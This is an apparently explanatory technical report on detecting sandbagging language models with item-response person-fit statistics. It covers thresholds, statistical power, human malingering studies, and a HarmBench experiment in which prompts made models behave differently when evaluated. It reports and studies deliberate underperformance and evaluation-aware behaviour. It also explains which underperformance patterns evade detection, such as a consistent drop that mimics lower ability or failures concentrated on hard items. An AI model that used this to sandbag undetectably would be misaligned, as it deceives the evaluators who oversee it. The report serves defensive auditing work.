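An auditor can set the threshold by simulation, without a formula for the distribution of lz. The auditor takes the suspect model's estimated ability, calculates its probability of passing each item, and uses those probabilities to simulate thousands of response patterns. The auditor then re-estimates ability from each simulated pattern and calculates lz at that estimate. For a 5% false-positive rate, the threshold is the value that 5% of the simulated lz values fall below.

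The auditor needs to re-estimate ability for each simulated pattern. Reusing the suspect model's estimate for all of them gives the distribution for a known ability, which is too wide.

The same procedure works for U3, H^T and other indices with no theoretical distribution. According to RDocumentation, the cutoff function in PerFit uses 1,000 bootstrap resamples by default and reports a standard error and confidence interval for the cutoff. A threshold based on 1,000 independent artificial patterns sets a 5% rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and 10,000 patterns narrow this to about 0.4. Generating more patterns takes very little compute because it doesn't require querying a language model.

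Each ability level needs its own simulation. In *The many null distributions of person fit indices* (1990), Molenaar and Hoijtink found that the null distribution differs considerably between ability levels, so a single cutoff gives some test-takers a higher risk of a false alarm than others. *A bootstrap approach to evaluating person and item fit* (2013) compared rule-of-thumb cutoffs with simulated ones on three datasets and concluded that the rule-of-thumb cutoffs can flag too many people or too few.

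Simulation has a weakness because artificial test-takers fit the item response model perfectly. They answer related prompts independently, and no judge misscores them. If real models depart from the 2PL for innocent reasons, too many honest models will fall below the simulated threshold. A check on the overall false-positive rate may not reveal the problem. In the simulations of *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification*, false-positive rates at particular abilities could be greatly inflated even when the overall rate looked acceptable.

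Simulations also usually treat the item parameters as exact, as Gorney and colleagues did. This assumption suits a test calibrated on thousands of people better than one calibrated on 170 models. An auditor can allow for uncertainty in the parameters by recalibrating the test on resampled sets of reference models and generating each artificial pattern from a different set of the resulting estimates.

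Estimating parameters from aberrant answers causes a further error. Guo and Wind (2021), in *An Iterative Parametric Bootstrap Approach to Evaluating Rater Fit*, studied the related problem of finding erratic human graders. Simulating cutoffs in the ordinary way gave highly inflated false-positive rates and fairly low detection rates, and an iterative version improved both.

### Percentiles of the reference models

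The third source of a threshold is the reference models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated lz for 171 genuine models on 196 HarmBench items and took the 10th percentile, −0.87, as their cutoff. They describe the 10% as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor is willing to re-examine needlessly.

This method accounts for the ordinary misfit of real AI models, including misfit caused by judges' errors and by a 2PL model that is only roughly right. But it has sampling error that more computation cannot remove. With 171 independent models, the standard error of a 10% rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/171), or 2.3 percentage points, so the true false-positive rate at a cutoff set for 10% could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. If similarities within model families reduce the effective sample to 50 models, the range widens to about 2% to 18%.

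Stricter thresholds are even less certain. A 1% cutoff from 171 models depends on the lowest one or two values in the cohort. If the auditor uses the second-lowest value as the cutoff, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3%.

The item parameters were also estimated using the reference models' answers, so they partly fit those models' quirks. An equally ordinary new model will therefore tend to fit slightly worse, and the real false-positive rate for new models may exceed 10%. Cross-validation avoids this problem. The calibrator leaves out a tenth of the models, or one whole family, estimates the item parameters from the rest, and calculates lz for the models left out, repeating the process until every model has been left out once.

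Aberrant models in the cohort cause the opposite error. If 5% of the reference models sandbag and they have the lowest lz values, they fill half of the bottom tenth. A threshold at the 10th percentile then flags only about 5% of the honest models, and a new sandbagging model needs a lower lz value to be flagged than it would if the cohort were all honest. Aberrant models also distort the item parameters, which makes sandbagging even harder to detect. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which lz* detected 96% of careless test-takers when they made up 10% of the data, but 76% when they made up 30%.

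Chen and colleagues address this by clustering the test-takers first, estimating the item parameters from the cluster that seems to have tried, and then calculating lz*. Braeken and van Laar (2025), in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, instead estimate everything at once, using a statistical model with an extra component for people who answer in the aberrant way of interest. Both methods require some idea of what the aberrant answers look like.

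A single percentile for the whole cohort also doesn't account for how the spread of lz varies with ability. Splitting 171 models into five groups by ability leaves about 34 in each, too few to estimate a 10th percentile well. Using the percentile of lz* instead of lz is an easy improvement, because lz* has nearly the same spread at every ability, so the auditor can pool the models with less distortion.

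### Why −0.87 and not −1.28

The 10th percentile of a standard normal distribution is −1.28, but for the genuine models on HarmBench it was −0.87, so they had noticeably fewer low values than that distribution predicts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not explain the gap, and the explanations below are inferences. If the models' values were normally distributed with a mean of 0, a 10th percentile of −0.87 would imply a standard deviation of 0.68. If the standard deviation were 1, it would imply a mean of 0.41. Smaller changes to both would also roughly match, since a standard deviation of 0.85 and a mean of 0.2 give −0.89.

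If the models are independent, −0.87 is about three standard errors from −1.28, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. With an effective sample of 50, the distance is 1.7 standard errors, and chance could explain much of the gap.

The reduction in variance from estimating ability certainly contributes. In the ten-item test, the standard deviation falls to 0.85 at an ability of 1.5, and HarmBench would produce a similar reduction for models much stricter or more permissive than its typical item requires. How much it contributes depends on where the 196 item difficulties lie relative to the models' abilities.

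The posterior mode underestimates the ability of strong models, which probably raises their lz a little. Passes on hard items are more surprising at the lower estimate, which lowers lz. But if most items are easy for the model, it also passes more of them than expected, which raises lz by more. On a 200-item version of the ten-item test, the net effect would be to raise the average lz by about 0.15 at θ = 1.5.

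The priors on the item parameters could have a larger effect, because discriminations that are too low raise lz for most of the cohort. Language models may also answer more predictably than people. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a language model answered questionnaire items in the roles of many invented people. On scales calibrated on humans, its answers to 12 of the 14 items were far more predictable than people's, with an infit between 0.45 and 0.68, compared with a human range of 0.80 to 1.27.

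That finding does not carry over directly, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated HarmBench on language models. When the questionnaire study calibrated its items on the language model's answers, the extra order appeared as a wider spread of item difficulties, not as a low infit. Predictable answering would therefore affect lz only if something such as a prior kept the item parameters from adapting fully.

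Other known defects would probably push the cutoff the other way, because each should produce more low values. A model with a guessing floor fits the HarmBench data slightly better than the 2PL does, the items may measure more than one trait, and some reference models may be aberrant. Recalculating the cohort's values as lz*, with cross-validated item parameters, would show how much of the gap remains.

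Until someone does that, −0.87 applies only to this set of items, this cohort and this way of estimating ability. Under a standard normal distribution it would flag 19% of ordinary models, so an auditor who copied it to another benchmark could get twice the intended number of false alarms. Using −1.28 on HarmBench would be too strict, because it would flag only about 3% of ordinary models if the cohort's values are normal with a standard deviation of 0.68.

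For a new benchmark, it seems best to calculate both a cohort percentile and a simulated threshold. If they roughly agree, the auditor can use the simulation to set stricter levels than the cohort could support. If many more reference models fall below the simulated threshold than expected, the item response model probably doesn't fully describe ordinary answers, and the cohort percentile is the safer choice.

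### What a flag is worth

The false-positive rate is the chance that an honest model gets flagged. An auditor who sees a flag wants to know the chance that the flagged model is sandbagging, which also depends on how common sandbagging is.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 models, of which 50 sandbag. A test with 90% power and a 10% false-positive rate flags 45 of the sandbagging models and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so about one in three of the 140 flags is correct. The table gives the share of correct flags for other cases, with power held at 90%.

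| Share of models that sandbag | False-positive rate 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 82% | 96% |

Nobody knows the true share of sandbagging models, so an auditor cannot read the value of a flag from the table. The table still shows that a flag at a 10% false-positive rate is weak evidence unless there is already reason for suspicion. Such a flag multiplies the odds of sandbagging by nine, which is a lot for a screening test but not enough to accuse a developer. The columns for 5% and 1% overstate the value of a flag, because power falls when the threshold becomes stricter.

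In this example, the absence of a flag is more informative than a flag. Only 5 of the 860 unflagged models sandbag, so the chance that a model is sandbagging drops from 5% to 0.6% if it isn't flagged. This estimate applies only to the kinds of sandbagging that the test detects 90% of the time.

Testing agencies have long faced this problem when accusing examinees of cheating. Sinharay notes that a false alarm can have severe consequences for an examinee and that experts recommend conservative thresholds. Sinharay also notes that investigators should combine person fit with other evidence, such as seating charts, video surveillance and follow-up interviews. An auditor of language models can use a lenient threshold to choose which models to examine, then likewise require separate evidence before drawing a conclusion. If a second test had the same power and false-positive rate, and its errors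 were independent of the first test's, about four in five of the models that failed both would be sandbagging.

Running the same items again is not such a test, because an honest model that misfits due to an unusual mix of training data will misfit on the second run too.

### Several benchmarks or many models

An auditor who makes more comparisons will raise more false alarms. If an honest model takes eight benchmarks, each with a 10% false-positive rate, and its results are independent, its chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Misfit on one benchmark probably makes misfit on similar ones more likely, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 10%.

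The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10% or less over eight benchmarks, the auditor uses a rate of 1.25% for each. A cohort of 171 models is too small to set a threshold at that rate, since the threshold would depend on about two models. The auditor therefore has to rely on lz* or simulation, and on the assumptions behind them.

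Combining the benchmarks into one test avoids some of this loss. For example, the auditor can add a model's eight lz* values and divide by √8, which again gives an approximately standard normal value if the eight are independent. This test works well for detecting mild misfit on every benchmark but poorly for detecting sandbagging on a single benchmark, because the seven ordinary values dilute the unusual one.

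When an auditor screens many models, some false alarms are almost inevitable. At a 10% false-alarm rate, an average of four out of 40 honest models will be flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flags that are false, rather than the chance of any false flag. *Measuring stress in Australia* used it to handle multiple tests in a Rasch analysis of a stress questionnaire.

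The auditor first converts each model's statistic to a p-value, the chance that an ordinary model would have a value at least as low. The auditor then ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k whose p-value is no greater than kq/m, where q is the tolerated share of flags that are false. The auditor flags the models at ranks 1 to k.

With 40 models and q = 10%, flagging a single model requires a p-value of 0.25% or less. A comparison with 171 reference models cannot give a p-value below 1/172, or about 0.6%. This procedure therefore cannot flag just one or two models. The smallest group it can flag is three models, all of which must score below every reference model.

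## What determines statistical power on a benchmark

Power is the share of aberrant models that a person-fit statistic flags at a given false-positive rate. Meijer and Sijtsma conclude in *Methodology Review* (2001) that power depends on the type of misfit. It also depends on the number of items, their difficulties and discriminations, the model's ability and the share of answers the misfit affects. Each simulation study fixes these factors at a few values, so its detection rates may not hold for another test. André Rupp's systematic review in *Psychological Test and Assessment Modeling* (2013) examines how far such results generalise.

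Much of the simulation evidence below comes from Armstrong and colleagues' 121-item test (see the section on lz). In its standard form, the difficulties are evenly spaced from −2.7 to 2.7, the average discrimination is 1 and the average guessing floor is 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues simulated underperformance by setting the chance of a correct answer to 20% on 18, 24 or 36 randomly chosen items. Unless otherwise noted, the detection rates below use estimated ability, so the false-positive rate on the standard test was usually between 1% and 4% instead of 5%.

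### A model that discards 30% of its correct answers

Suppose a model with a true ability of 1.5 takes the ten-item test and throws away 30% of its correct answers at random. The average number of items it passes drops from 7.4 to 5.2. Under the Rasch model, that average corresponds to an ability of about 0.11, which is roughly what the auditor will estimate.

The table compares the model's actual chance of passing each item with that of an honest model of ability 0.11. The last row gives each item's average contribution to the numerator of lz.

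| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model at 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Discarding model | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Contribution | −0.54 | −0.36 | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.24 | −0.25 |

The discarding model's success rate declines too slowly as the items get harder, so it fails too many easy items and passes too many hard ones. Both lower lz. The contributions add up to −1.90, and dividing by the standard deviation at an ability of 0.11, which is 1.57, gives an expected lz of about −1.21.

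Repeating the ten difficulties until the test has n items increases the expected numerator in proportion to n but the standard deviation only in proportion to √n. The expected lz is therefore −1.21 × √(n/10), which is −2.4 with 40 items and −3.8 with 100.

To turn this into power, the auditor also needs the spread of lz among discarding models. The variance calculation from the previous section, with the discarding model's probabilities in place of the honest ones, gives a standard deviation of about 1.33. It exceeds 1 because random discarding makes answers to easy items harder to predict. With a cutoff of −1.645, power is then approximately

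Φ((1.21 × √(n/10) − 1.645) / 1.33),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. With 40 items the value in brackets is 0.59, so power is about 72%. With 100 items it is about 95%.

### Fewer discarded answers

Smaller losses are much harder to detect. If the model discards only 10% of its correct answers, its estimated ability falls to about 1.0 and the expected lz* is −0.56 × √(n/10). The calculation uses lz* because the correction for estimating ability matters at this level, whereas lz and lz* are practically equal in the 30% case. The table gives the power at a 5% false-positive rate for three sizes of loss.

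| Items | 5% lost | 10% lost | 30% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 25% | 52% |
| 40 | 19% | 34% | 72% |
| 100 | 28% | 54% | 95% |
| 200 | 41% | 75% | over 99% |
| 400 | 60% | 93% | over 99% |

For 80% power, an auditor needs about 50 items if the model discards 30%, 230 if it discards 10%, and 740 if it discards 5%. A stricter threshold lowers power considerably. At a 1% false-positive rate, a 200-item test detects only about 55% of the models that discard 10%. These figures assume normal distributions and exact item parameters, and they may be several points off on the shortest tests.

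Armstrong and colleagues also found higher detection rates when a larger share of items was altered. Among examinees of average ability, lz detected 53% with 18 of the 121 items altered, 67% with 24 and 83% with 36. Altering an item does not change the answer if the examinee would have failed it anyway, so altering 18 items changed about 10 answers.

Detection power rises with the share of correct answers a model discards, but only up to a point. In the ten-difficulty example, the expected lz* is about −1.5 × √(n/10) when the model discards half its correct answers, but it shrinks towards zero as the share approaches 100%. A model that fails nearly every item looks like a very weak model, and its few remaining correct answers provide little evidence of an aberrant pattern.

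### Discrimination, spread of difficulties and ability

The next table varies the earlier example of a model that discards 30% of its correct answers, changing one feature at a time. The last row changes two features, making the items both easy and similar.

| Change to the example | Expected lz*, 40 items | Power, 40 items | Power, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.4 | 72% | 95% |
| Discrimination 0.5 | −0.9 | 23% | 40% |
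| Discrimination 2 | −7.0 | 99% | over 99% |
| Difficulties half as spread out | −1.3 | 36% | 63% |
| True ability 0 | −1.1 | 33% | 54% |
| True ability 4 | −4.3 | 96% | over 99% |
| All difficulties between −3 and −2 | −0.8 | 20% | 35% |

Item discrimination affects power the most. When it is high, an honest model passes nearly every item below its ability and fails nearly every item above it, so failing an easy item is unusual. Such failures are common among honest models when discrimination is low. Halving discrimination from 1 to 0.5 cuts the expected lz* by almost two-thirds, and an auditor would need nearly eight times as many items to compensate. In simulations by Armstrong and colleagues, with 18 altered items and test-takers of average ability, the detection rate rose from 20% at an average discrimination of 0.5 to 53% at 1 and 82% at 1.5.

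Like low discrimination, guessing reduces power, because it makes passes on hard items less surprising. In the same condition, lowering the average guessing floor from 0.2 to 0.1 raised detection from 53% to 63%, and raising it to 0.25 lowered detection to 47%. Other things being equal, person-fit statistics should therefore work better on free-form responses than on multiple choice.

Power depends on the spread of item difficulties because lz compares answers on easy items with answers on hard ones. If every item had the same difficulty and discrimination, there would be no expected order for a model's answers to violate, and adding items would not help.

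lz can lose most of its power when item difficulties span a narrow range. Armstrong and colleagues altered 36 items for examinees with an ability of 2 and then narrowed the range of difficulties. lz detected practically all of these examinees with the full range from −2.7 to 2.7, 76% with difficulties from 0 to 2.7, 31% from 1 to 2.7, and only 4.5% from 2 to 2.7. Part of the decline occurs because examinees pass fewer items on a harder test and so have fewer correct answers to lose. Items in the last range would still measure these examinees well because the difficulties are close to their ability, so measuring ability precisely and detecting misfit require different items.

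A stronger model is easier to catch when it underperforms at random, provided the item difficulties are spread out. It has more passes to lose, and it still passes too many hard items for its estimated ability. In the simulations, altering 18 items led to detection rates of 53% at an ability of 0, 90% at 1 and over 99% at 2. Saturation alone therefore does not ruin a person-fit audit. It is damaging when nearly all the items are easy and differ little in difficulty, as in the last row of the table, because a model that discards 30% of its answers then looks like an ordinary model of lower ability.

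Earlier studies reached broadly similar conclusions. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Reise and Due (1991) found that lz was most efficient on long tests with varied difficulties and little guessing. Reise (1995) found that detection was best when trait levels were far from the item difficulties, but the later simulations show that this is not always true.

### Which answers the model changes

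Losing the same number of correct answers can produce a very low, an ordinary or a very high lz. The table shows four ways the average score of the model with ability 1.5 could fall from 74% to 52%. The estimated ability is about 0.11 in all four cases.

| Correct answers lost | Expected lz, 10 items | 40 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the easiest items | −3.3 | −6.7 | −10.5 |
| At random | −1.2 | −2.4 | −3.8 |
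| In the proportions of an honest model at 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the hardest items | +1.1 | +2.3 | +3.6 |

Selective sandbagging on one topic usually resembles the second row. Suppose the topic makes up 30% of the benchmark, its questions have the same range of difficulties as the rest, and the model fails them all. The average success rate at each difficulty is then the same as with random discarding, and so is the expected lz. With 40 items, power is about 82% instead of 72%, because lz varies less when failure on the topic is certain. If the topic consists mainly of hard questions, as hazardous chemistry might, the result shifts towards the last row and a one-sided test loses its power.

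Power also depends on the direction of the change. Among examinees of average ability, Armstrong and colleagues detected 53% when they altered 18 items downwards, but only 28% when they turned 18 items into passes. Guessing contributes to this gap, but turning items into passes also changed fewer answers, about 7 instead of 10.

On easy tests, extra passes can raise lz, so detection may fall below the false-positive rate, a property that makes the statistical test biased. When ability was known to be −1 and item difficulties ranged from −2.7 to −1, lz flagged about 5% of ordinary examinees, but only 0.9% of those with 18 items changed to passes and 0.07% of those with 36 changed. In a similar case, with ability at −2 and difficulties from −2.7 to −2, flagging unusually high lz values instead caught 64% of aberrant examinees.

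This case is relevant to a model that makes itself look safer by refusing more. If it already refuses most of the harmful requests on a benchmark, the extra refusals complete the expected pattern. A model that refuses every request passes every item and so makes no Guttman errors.

### A consistent drop in ability is invisible

The third row of the table describes a model that underperforms without any misfit. Its true ability is 1.5, but it passes each item independently with the probability that the item response model assigns to an ability of 0.11. To do this, it would discard about 6% of its correct answers on the easiest item, 67% on the hardest, and intermediate shares on the others.

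No person-fit statistic can detect this model, and the proof is short. Let x be a response pattern and Pⱼ(θ) the chance of passing item j at ability θ. The probability that the sandbagging model produces x is

∏ⱼ Pⱼ(0.11)^xⱼ · (1 − Pⱼ(0.11))^(1 − xⱼ).

An honest model with an ability of 0.11 produces x with the same probability, so the two models have the same distribution over all response patterns. A person-fit statistic is a function of the pattern, so its distribution is also the same for both models, and any threshold flags them equally often. If a threshold flags 5% of honest models at that ability, it also flags 5% of these sandbagging models.

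The argument does not depend on the number of items, so a thousand items give no more power than ten. It does not depend on the choice of statistic either, so the result covers lz, U3, H^T and any future index. An auditor can detect the drop only with information from outside these answers, such as an earlier honest run.

A real model would probably imitate lower ability imperfectly. It might misjudge the difficulty of some items, or its failures might cluster in ways that violate local independence. With enough items, even small errors may be detectable. A model could also produce the response pattern of a less able one without judging difficulty at all, if whatever lowers its performance affects hard items more than easy ones in roughly the way lower ability does.

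### The most powerful test against one kind of aberrance

Between the extremes in the table, an auditor may wonder whether a better statistic than lz would detect more. Levine and Drasgow answered this in *Optimal appropriateness measurement* (1988) by treating the audit as a choice between two hypotheses, normal answering and one specified kind of aberrant answering. The best statistic is the likelihood ratio,

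Λ(x) = probability of x under the specified aberrance / probability of x under normal answering.

The auditor flags a pattern when Λ is above a cutoff. Since ability is unknown, both probabilities are averages over a distribution of abilities.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other statistic calculated from the same answers has higher power than Λ against that aberrance at the same false-positive rate. Drasgow, Levine and Zickar restate this for person fit in *Optimal Identification of Mismeasured Individuals*. Each pattern the auditor flags adds its probability under normal answering to the false-positive rate, which is capped at 5%, and its probability under the aberrance to the power. Λ is the ratio of the second probability to the first, so the auditor gets the most power by flagging the patterns with the highest Λ until the false-positive rate reaches 5%.

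Calculating Λ can take a lot of computation. If a model changes its answers on 18 of 121 items and the auditor doesn't know which, the numerator is an average over about 10²¹ possible sets of items. Levine and Drasgow describe a recursion that greatly reduces the work. A recursion of this kind can go through the items one at a time and keep a running total for each possible number of altered items so far, which takes about two thousand steps for each ability level instead of 10²¹.

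For the model that discards 30% at random, using the likelihood ratio's item weights would raise the power on 40 items only from about 72% to about 74%, because lz already weights easy and hard items almost correctly. Other cases are less favourable to lz. *Optimal detection of certain forms of inappropriate test scores* (Drasgow and Levine, 1986) compared two standardised log-likelihood indices with the optimal index on a long test. At low false-alarm rates, one of them detected about 65% as many spuriously high scores as the optimal index. Both were far from optimal at detecting the spuriously low scores expected from people with reading problems or poor test strategies.

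Power is much higher when the auditor knows which items to suspect. Suppose a 100-item benchmark has ten chemistry items, one at each of the benchmark's ten difficulty levels, and a model of ability 1.5 fails all ten. The lz* for the whole benchmark detects this only about 55% of the time. But an honest model of that ability would have a probability of about one in 100 million of failing all ten, so a test of those items alone would detect the model practically every time, even after allowing for error in an ability estimate based on the other 90 items.

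However, such a test targets only one kind of aberrance, so a test for failed chemistry questions may have no power against failures in biology. Such tests also rely more heavily on their assumptions. *The Lack of Robustness of a Statistic Based on the Neyman–Pearson Lemma* examines how wrong assumptions affect one of these statistics, which detects examinees who saw a known set of items in advance.

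No general index can avoid this trade-off. Truong, Tu and colleagues demonstrate it in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* for the related problem of finding flawed items. They simulated 100 language models answering 200 questions and defined the flawed questions as those with negative discrimination. Only estimated discrimination found them reliably, while four other measures and three ways of combining the measures did about as well as chance. The simulation illustrates the trade-off because its definition of a flaw favoured estimated discrimination.

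The likelihood ratio also confirms the result on consistent drops. If an aberrant model is specified to answer exactly like an honest model of ability 0.11, and the auditor compares it with honest models of that ability, Λ equals 1 for every pattern, so even the most powerful test cannot distinguish it from them.

### Power on real benchmarks

Benchmarks have a great advantage over human exams because they are longer. Even the smallest of the eight safety benchmarks has 200 items. By the calculation above, 200 well-spread items with a discrimination of 1 are ample for detecting a model that discards 30% of its answers, and fairly good for detecting one that discards 10%.

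Several features of real benchmarks reduce this advantage. Items vary widely in discrimination, so a minority of them may supply most of the power. Near-copies of a prompt add little information. If 200 items are 100 pairs of exact duplicates, the benchmark has the power of a 100-item test once the auditor has corrected the threshold. Items can also be similar in difficulty, as when most models refuse most of the harmful requests.

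Armstrong and colleagues ran simulations on an artificial test and then on real items from the Law School Admission Test, the American exam for law school applicants. The results were similar, but estimating ability from the answers reduced power more with the real items. They attribute this to the smaller number of items (101), less evenly spread difficulties and lower discriminations.

Errors in the item parameters reduce power further. The simulated detection rates in this section come from tests with known parameters, so they are best read as upper limits.

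Extra items also stop helping if honest models deviate slightly from the item response model. These deviations are consistent across items, so their effect on lz grows with √n, where n is the number of items, just as the effect of sandbagging does. Suppose they make the lz* of honest models vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(n/10), in addition to chance variation. The auditor then has to lower the threshold as the test gets longer to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. The power to detect a model that discards 10% of its answers is about 37% with 100 items and 50% with 400, compared with 54% and 93% without the deviations. Power never exceeds about 58%, however long the benchmark is.

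An auditor can estimate a benchmark's power before querying the suspect model. The reference models' real answers are a better starting point than simulated ones because they include the misfit that honest models ordinarily show. The auditor takes each honest pattern, changes some answers in the way the sandbagging is expected to, re-estimates ability and counts how many altered patterns fall below the threshold. The auditor then repeats this with different shares of altered answers, and with failures at random, by topic and on hard items, to find the smallest change the benchmark can reliably detect. If that is 20% of the answers, an unflagged model could still be sandbagging on a smaller share.

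## Experiments on deliberate underperformance

Neuropsychologists have tried to detect deliberate failure for much longer than AI evaluators have. Courts and insurers ask them whether a claimant's memory or reasoning is really as poor as the test scores suggest. *Use of the VIP Test in Forensic Assessment*, a chapter of a manual from the test publisher Pearson, cites a survey of more than 30,000 cases that put the rate of feigned impairment at 29% in personal injury cases and 19% in criminal ones. It also describes experiments in which neuropsychologists did no better than chance at picking out faked test records.

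### People who feign low ability

The simplest objective method is a forced-choice test, in which every question has two possible answers. Someone who has truly lost the memory or ability being tested gets about half right by guessing. On 100 questions, guessing produces fewer than 40 correct answers less than 2% of the time, so a lower score suggests that the person recognised the correct answers and avoided them. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that this criterion catches 40% to 60% of fakers in laboratory studies and clears about 95% of genuine performers.

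It misses so many fakers because they often mix right and wrong answers to stay close to chance. In the studies that Orthey and colleagues review, 45% to 50% of fakers said they had done this, while about 40% said they had chosen wrong answers on purpose.

A second method, like the person response function, relates performance to item difficulty. Pearson traces it to the psychologist Rey in 1941 and also cites Gudjonsson and Shackleton's 1986 work with Raven's matrices, a reasoning test that uses patterns with a missing piece. Orthey and colleagues describe a later study by Frederick and Foster, who gave people 100 two-choice problems about relationships among abstract figures. Patients with real impairments could solve the easiest problems, while even healthy people had to guess on the hardest. Honest performers did worse as the items got harder, whereas the fakers scored below chance on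 the easy items and rose towards chance on the hard ones. The fakers' pattern is the kind that makes lz strongly negative.

Hiscock and Hiscock reported a single case of a patient who made the same mistake. The patient had to remember a five-digit number and then pick it out from two alternatives, in three blocks of 24 trials with delays of 5, 10 and 15 seconds. The delays made no real difference to difficulty, since a five-year-old did better than chance on all three blocks. The patient scored at chance in the first block and below chance in the other two. Hiscock and Hiscock concluded that fakers adjust their performance to how hard the test seems.

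Frederick turned these performance curves into a commercial test, the Validity Indicator Profile (VIP), which has 100 nonverbal problems and 78 word-definition problems. *Development and Validation of the Validity Indicator Profile* (Frederick and Crosby, 2000) sorts test-takers into four styles by effort and intention. Compliant people try hard to answer correctly, careless people make little effort to answer correctly, malingering people try hard to answer wrongly, and "irrelevant" responders make little effort to answer wrongly. Frederick and Crosby developed the test on 1,048 people and checked it on 262 others and 100 randomly generated answer sheets. The 262 included 61 people with brain injuries and 49 whom they considered at risk of malingering.

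Pearson, which sells the VIP, reports that the nonverbal part classified 79% of the sample correctly. It also warns that the VIP will generally classify answers as invalid if they come from people who are illiterate or have a significant intellectual disability. One of the VIP's measures resembles a person-fit statistic. It estimates the highest difficulty at which a person can still do better than chance, then identifies where the same person did worse than that ability implies.

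Some tests for faking work well using only the total score. *Assessment of feigned cognitive impairment in severe traumatic brain injury patients* evaluated a picture memory test with easy and hard items. A cutoff on the total score correctly classified 95% of the healthy people and 93% of the brain-injured people in the malingering group, while wrongly flagging none of the healthy controls and 5% of the brain-injured controls. Using only the easy items or only the hard items worked slightly less well. A total score can reveal faking when even severely injured patients pass most of the items, because a lower score is then suspicious. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a capability benchmark, because a weak model can fail almost every item without deliberately underperforming.

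Orthey and colleagues tested whether difficulty can also expose fakers who try to score at chance. They told students to feign red-green colour blindness and asked them to pick the green square from a red and green pair in 100 trials. The analysis included only the 73 who said they had deliberately mixed right and wrong answers. For 36 of them, the colours varied from solid to nearly transparent. A colour-blind person would guess however solid the colours were, but a faker might assume that anyone could tell two solid colours apart.

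The total number of correct answers did not separate fakers from simulated colour-blind people when the colours were always solid (AUC 0.53). When opacity varied, the link between opacity and correct answers separated the two groups moderately well (AUC 0.70). This link was statistically significant for 27.8% of the fakers, against 5% of the simulated cases. But among the fakers with a significant link, 60% did better on solid colours and 40% did worse.

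### Models told to be more cautious on HarmBench

The main experiment on language models tested a change meant to raise scores instead of lowering them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the 196 items of HarmBench's standard subset, on which a model passes by refusing a harmful request. A system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. Models that followed the prompt refused more requests, so their scores and estimated "ability" rose.

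The prompts came in three framings, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call plain, persona and incentive. Each framing had three scopes. Uniform prompts applied to every item, targeted prompts applied only to the harm category in which the model was weakest, and triggered prompts applied only when a certain phrase appeared. The auditor did not know which runs came from sandbagging models and had no honest run of the suspect model for comparison. A run was flagged if its lz was −0.87 or lower, the cutoff that 10% of the genuine models fell below.

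The table gives the number of flagged runs, with exact 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues publish the counts without margins of error. The intervals are calculated from those counts by the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution directly and so works for small samples.

| Scope | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
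| Targeted | 10/11 (59–99.8%) | 10/10 (69–100%) | 8/10 (44–97%) | 28/31 = 90% (74–98%) |
| Triggered | 10/10 (69–100%) | 10/10 (69–100%) | 9/10 (55–99.7%) | 29/30 = 97% (83–99.9%) |
| Uniform | 2/11 (2–52%) | 2/10 (3–56%) | 7/10 (35–93%) | 11/31 = 35% (19–55%) |

Person fit clearly detected selective sandbagging in this setting. Even in the least favourable cell, it flagged 8 of 10 runs, with an interval far above the 10% false-positive rate. Under the plain framing, lz flagged 10 of 11 targeted runs and 2 of 11 uniform ones. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 500 times if targeted and uniform runs were equally likely to be flagged.

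The intervals in the last column are probably too narrow. Every cell has 10 or 11 runs, which suggests that the same 10 or 11 models went through all nine conditions. If so, the 31 targeted runs are repeated measurements of those models, and the true uncertainty about a new model lies between the pooled interval and the much wider single-cell intervals.

Selective caution causes misfit because a hard item on HarmBench is a request that only strict models refuse. A permissive model given a targeted prompt refuses borderline requests in one category while answering blatant ones in others, so it passes hard items and fails easy ones. The targeted and triggered prompts raised estimated ability by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits (the units of θ), so an auditor who looked only at the overall score would have little reason for suspicion.

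The detection rate is higher than expected for a test with average discriminations. Suppose a model of ability 0 takes a 200-item version of the ten-item test and refuses everything in a category that contains a tenth of the items at each difficulty. Its estimated ability rises by about 0.3, as in the experiment, and its expected lz is about −1.0. At a 10% false-positive rate, lz would flag only about 40% of such runs. If every discrimination were 2 instead of 1, the expected lz would be about −2.6 and about 90% would be flagged. Sharply discriminating items could therefore explain the result, and the detection rate might be much lower on a benchmark with flatter items.

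There is no good evidence that person fit detected uniform caution in the runs with plain and persona framings. The lz statistic flagged 4 of these 21 runs (19%, with an interval from 5% to 42%), which is compatible with the 10% rate among genuine models. This agrees with the theory, since a consistent change in answers looks like a different ability.

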